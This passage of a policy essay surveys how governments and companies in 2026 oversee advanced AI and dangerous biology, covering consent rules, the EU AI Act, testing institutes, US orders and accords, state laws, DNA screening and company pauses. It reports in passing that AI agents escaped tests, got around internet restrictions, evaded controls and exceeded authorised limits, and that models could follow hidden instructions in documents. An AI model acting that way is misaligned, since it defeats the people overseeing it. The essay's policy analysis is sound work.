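Bostrom's main safeguard for a surveillance system is to require consent from several independent parties, and the same rule could apply to any emergency power. Requiring more consents makes abuse harder but can also block a justified response. Suppose three key-holders decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of consenting to an abuse and a 90% chance of consenting in a real emergency. If all three must consent, the chance of approving an abuse falls to 0.1%, but the chance of approving a justified response also falls, to about 73%.

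| Consents required | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified response goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 3% | 97% |
| All three | 0.1% | 73% |

Requiring two of the three looks like a good compromise for a short restriction on a product. For mass surveillance, requiring all three would be safer. The calculation assumes that the three decide independently. If one president appointed them all, or if they all relied on the same secret report, requiring all three might offer little more protection than requiring one.

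A judge can be one of the people who must approve a restriction, but only if the judge hears both sides. Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, rejected 11 of about 34,000 surveillance requests, although it made the government revise others. The court normally heard only from the government. A court reviewing restrictions on dangerous technology could appoint a lawyer with security clearance to argue against them, and could give the affected company a quick appeal.

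Expiry dates work better if the people who use a power can't renew it themselves. Presidents can renew their own national emergencies. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, the head of the technical staff could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A similar rule would let a national regulator restrict a new product for 90 days, after which the legislature would have to vote to continue the restriction.

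### Help from AI

AI could speed up some of the body's work, such as sorting reports, searching scientific papers, comparing a new tool with earlier ones and drafting legal orders. Nobody seems to have published good evidence of how much time this would save a regulator. Suppose five of the 14 days in the worked example go on reading, analysis and drafting. If AI made that work ten times faster, the restriction would start after nine and a half days. The laboratory tests, the hearing and the judge's decision would still take most of the time.

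AI might make a bigger difference to verification. Ho and colleagues suggest that it could allow closer inspection of training runs without revealing secrets. For example, a program could check all of a company's training records inside the company's own data centre and report to inspectors only whether the company had broken a rule. The company and the inspectors would first have to examine the program and agree that it worked.

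The regulator would probably have to use AI made by the companies it regulates. A model might miss the same dangers as its developer, or follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads. Using models from several developers would help, as would having people check a random sample of the reports that AI dismissed. Neither would help much if all the models had the same weakness.

MacAskill wants the convention to take place late, partly because AI could by then make people much better at working out what to do. But he and Moorhouse expect treaties to be slow to negotiate. Both views can be right, because a government may understand a proposal perfectly and still refuse it. Stalin, for example, would probably still have wanted his own bomb even if AI had explained every detail of the Baruch Plan to him.

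## How the bodies that exist in late 2026 measure up

In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from the makers of the most advanced AI models, test the models and take them off the European market. By December the United States and Britain had testing institutes and several voluntary agreements, but neither national government had given a regulator comparable powers over AI developers.

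A useful body would see what developers are building, act before they release it, and compel them to cooperate. It would need to do this within weeks, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones in about four to eight months. To deal with weapons that AI helps invent, it would also need authority over technologies other than AI.

### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter rules for those that could cause widespread harm. Developers of the riskier models must try to misuse them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer. These rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and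 developers have longer to comply for models released before the rules took effect.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's main powers as evaluating a model, restricting access to it and fining its developer. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The 3% limit applies to companies with revenue above €500 million.

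The Commission's AI Office used its powers almost at once, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are not good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, which matters because they make most of the leading open-weight models.

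The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. No one could enforce those rules until more than five years after the proposal. A government that began a similar process after a danger became clear would almost certainly finish too late.

The Commission's power to act before a release is less certain. The Act gives it some early information, since a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 calculations. Stan writes that it can also evaluate models before release. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of the test and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers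 think even this goes too far, because they read the Act as covering only models already on the market.

The dispute affects the Commission's first big case. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office sent the requests, which concern the summer's hacking incidents, because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Both companies' models did the damage during tests, so if the lawyers are right, the Commission may have no authority over either incident. Even on the Commission's reading, its authority would begin only after a model had escaped.

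The Act also regulates models, not the things people make with them. The Commission can use it to ask whether a developer has checked that its model won't help someone make a virus, but not to stop that person from buying DNA.

### The British and American testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute still has no legal powers, but companies give it a good deal of access. The Next Web reported that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra before release with the model's cybersecurity filters switched off. The institute published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. It could have warned OpenAI privately much earlier, but it could not have delayed the release. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator, but the government's list of AI plans that month included no bill on the most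 advanced models.

The American institute, CAISI, is in much worse shape. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency now fills in.

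The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't check for interference unless the centre publishes its assessments.

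The centre still does some useful work with partners. In October the company Scale AI published a test it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous. The test could show officials where AI helps novices most, but it gives officials no power over the models or the chemicals.

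The centre also helped to write ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents evade their controls during training or testing. The practices, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that it has stopped before restarting the agents, and notifying the government.

### The American order on hacking ability

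In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that lets the government examine some models before release if their developers agree. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

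BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days should be enough for quick tests, since the regulator in the worked example took only 14 days to reach a restriction. But the government can do little with a bad result, because the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval.

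The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary arrangement, and they finished almost exactly on time, on 3 August. They worked very quickly, but they did not release the document, the tests or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported the next day in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

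Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might give attackers ideas. But the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from existing government-funded research centres, whose staff have the necessary security clearance and don't depend on AI companies for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. An outside check seems worth a few days' delay if the NSA might otherwise miss a dangerous model.

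The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, where companies and the government would find software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. This is the sort of defensive work that Toner wants governments to do before a capability spreads. The order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking.

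### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

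This would be a sensible way to run a safety programme, and it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But each company can choose its own auditor, there is no common method of testing, and the accord does not require anyone to delay a model that fails. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legal duties. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

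The accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so legislators could use it as a first draft. The accord would not bind the Chinese developers of open-weight models, and a law based on it would bind them only if they operated in the United States.

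Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. The Force will also examine how companies report AI incidents and whether the government could respond better with the powers it has.

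Nothing released by October gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance, where regulators worked out models of risk with the industry. That is a reasonable precedent for cooperation, but those regulators could also punish a bank that refused to cooperate. Clayton has also stressed that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests he would be reluctant to slow American companies down.

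The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. It will coordinate investigations and recommend priorities for enforcing existing law, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors have powers of compulsion, but they normally use them after someone has broken the law, and a prosecution would not undo the release of a pathogen.

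### State laws and the new Congress

The binding American rules on advanced AI come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and puts most of its duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety plan, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so officials have some view of systems the public has not seen. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

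Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. The law doesn't let the state delay a release.

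New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, just over a year after the governor signed it. It will shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and create an office to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the attack on Hugging Face had fallen under this law, OpenAI's 72 hours would have started only when the company worked out that its own agents were responsible.

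The federal government might also try to overturn such laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and Bracewell reports that the department's new task force will take over the group's work.

A national law would be harder to challenge, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill would struggle to get that many. He is more hopeful about measures to protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents to Congress and make them guard their models against theft. Congress could also attach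 AI rules to a bill that the government needs to keep running.

These measures would help officials learn of dangers sooner, which may be more useful than a larger fine. But the government would still have no regulator that could order a company to wait.

*Silicon Sovereigns* describes a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest", meaning that those best placed to govern AI are the least inclined to do it. The American government fits well, since most of the leading developers are under its jurisdiction. The EU has shown much more interest in regulating them, but its main leverage is access to its market.

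### Rules on DNA orders and dangerous research

Screening DNA orders is the most direct way to regulate an engineered pathogen, because a company can check an order before shipping it. In 2024 the American government published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen both orders and customers. It was not meant to bind customers who took no federal money. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

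Britain published voluntary guidance on screening in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and at that pace the Biotech Act would become law in 2029.

This delay is hard to justify because many companies already screen, and even Kapoor and Narayanan support better screening. The obstacle seems to be a lack of political attention, since few people object strongly.

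Someone with a private laboratory and no federal grants could avoid the July 2026 American policy on high-risk biology, which includes the funding ban on mirror bacteria. The American framework on DNA orders has the same gap.

### China and the United Nations

Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer many kinds of generative AI service to the Chinese public. The published standards for these assessments mainly cover banned political content, discrimination and privacy. The system shows that a government can require approval before release without stopping its AI industry, but not that officials can recognise a model that helps people make weapons.

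In September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Scher and colleagues recommend small first steps like this, but neither country can inspect anything in the other, and each still decides what to disclose.

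The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals and write reports that summarise the evidence without recommending policies. Its remit excludes military AI, so it is badly placed to advise on weapons. Its reports could help countries agree on the facts, but a yearly report would be too slow for a danger that spreads in four to eight months.

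The UN's advantage is its wide membership. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a UN review of seven prominent international efforts to govern AI, which found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them and more than a hundred countries belonged to none. A group of rich countries could regulate most of the world's advanced chips, but rules on pathogens need the other countries as well.

### Promises by the companies

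Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company would help nobody if less careful rivals carried on.

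That is a serious argument, and it also explains why voluntary restraint fails. When the race is close, a company is least likely to have a significant lead and faces the most pressure to cut corners. Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change suggested methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with the technology. Virkkunen put a simpler objection to the industry in October. According to cash.ch, she allowed that warnings about dangerous AI might be partly marketing, but said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

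Companies did stop some work later in the year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, and the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters.

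These pauses are better evidence of restraint than a written policy, because the companies lost time in a close race. But the pauses were short and came only after failures, and each company decided for itself when to resume. By November OpenAI was publishing danger grades for another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pausing to repair a faulty safeguard is in a company's own interest, since another attack could bring lawsuits and regulation. A harder test would be having to stop for months because of a danger to the public while the company's own systems were working as intended.

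In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested instead that companies could delay individual models when necessary, as Meta had done, and Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of what evaluators can learn from inside a company, but Anthropic invited METR in and kept much of the evidence from the public. A government inspector with the same access could at least pass all the evidence to someone with the power to act.

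### The bodies compared

| Body or rule | Status | Sees inside developers | Acts before release | Compels | Moves within weeks | Reaches beyond AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Power in force | Yes, through documents and tests | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Not under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Power in force | Partly, through plans and reports | No | Disclosure only | Yes, for incident reports | No |
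| US policy on high-risk biology | In force, with guidance due in January 2027 | No, it covers laboratories | Yes, for funded research | By withholding grants | Untested | Yes |
| US framework for DNA orders | Issued in 2024, ordered revised or replaced in 2025 | No, it covers DNA sellers | Yes, before shipment | Only through grants | No, the revision was late | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | Partly, through plans and reports | No | Disclosure only | Yes, for incident reports | No |
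| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Yes, if companies agree | Can test but not delay | No | Yes | No |
| CAISSI and the June order | Voluntary | Yes, if companies agree | Can test but not delay | No | Yes | No |
| White House accord | Promise | Through auditors the companies choose | Only if companies choose | No | Unknown | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advice, due about February 2027 | No | No | No | No | No |
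| US–China channel and dialogue | Promise | No | No | No | Perhaps, for incidents | No |
| UN scientific panel | Advice | No | No | No | No | No |
| Company pauses and evaluators | Promise | Yes, with redactions | Only if companies choose | No | Yes | No |

The two rules in the table that apply beyond AI both depend mainly on grants, and neither covers unexpected kinds of discovery. Suppose the company in the earlier example were American, and one of its employees noticed in December 2026 that its machine and software let untrained people do a dangerous biological task. If the company had not trained a very large AI model, California's law would not apply. The June order would not apply either, because the product can't hack anything. The rules on DNA orders might apply to some of the machine's customers, but only those with federal grants.

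The employee could still tell the FBI or a member of Congress, and the president might find an emergency power that applied. But officials would have to work out which power to use, find experts to test the product and defend the decision in court, with no staff assigned to these tasks in advance. If the company refused to stop selling the product, officials might need months to force it to.
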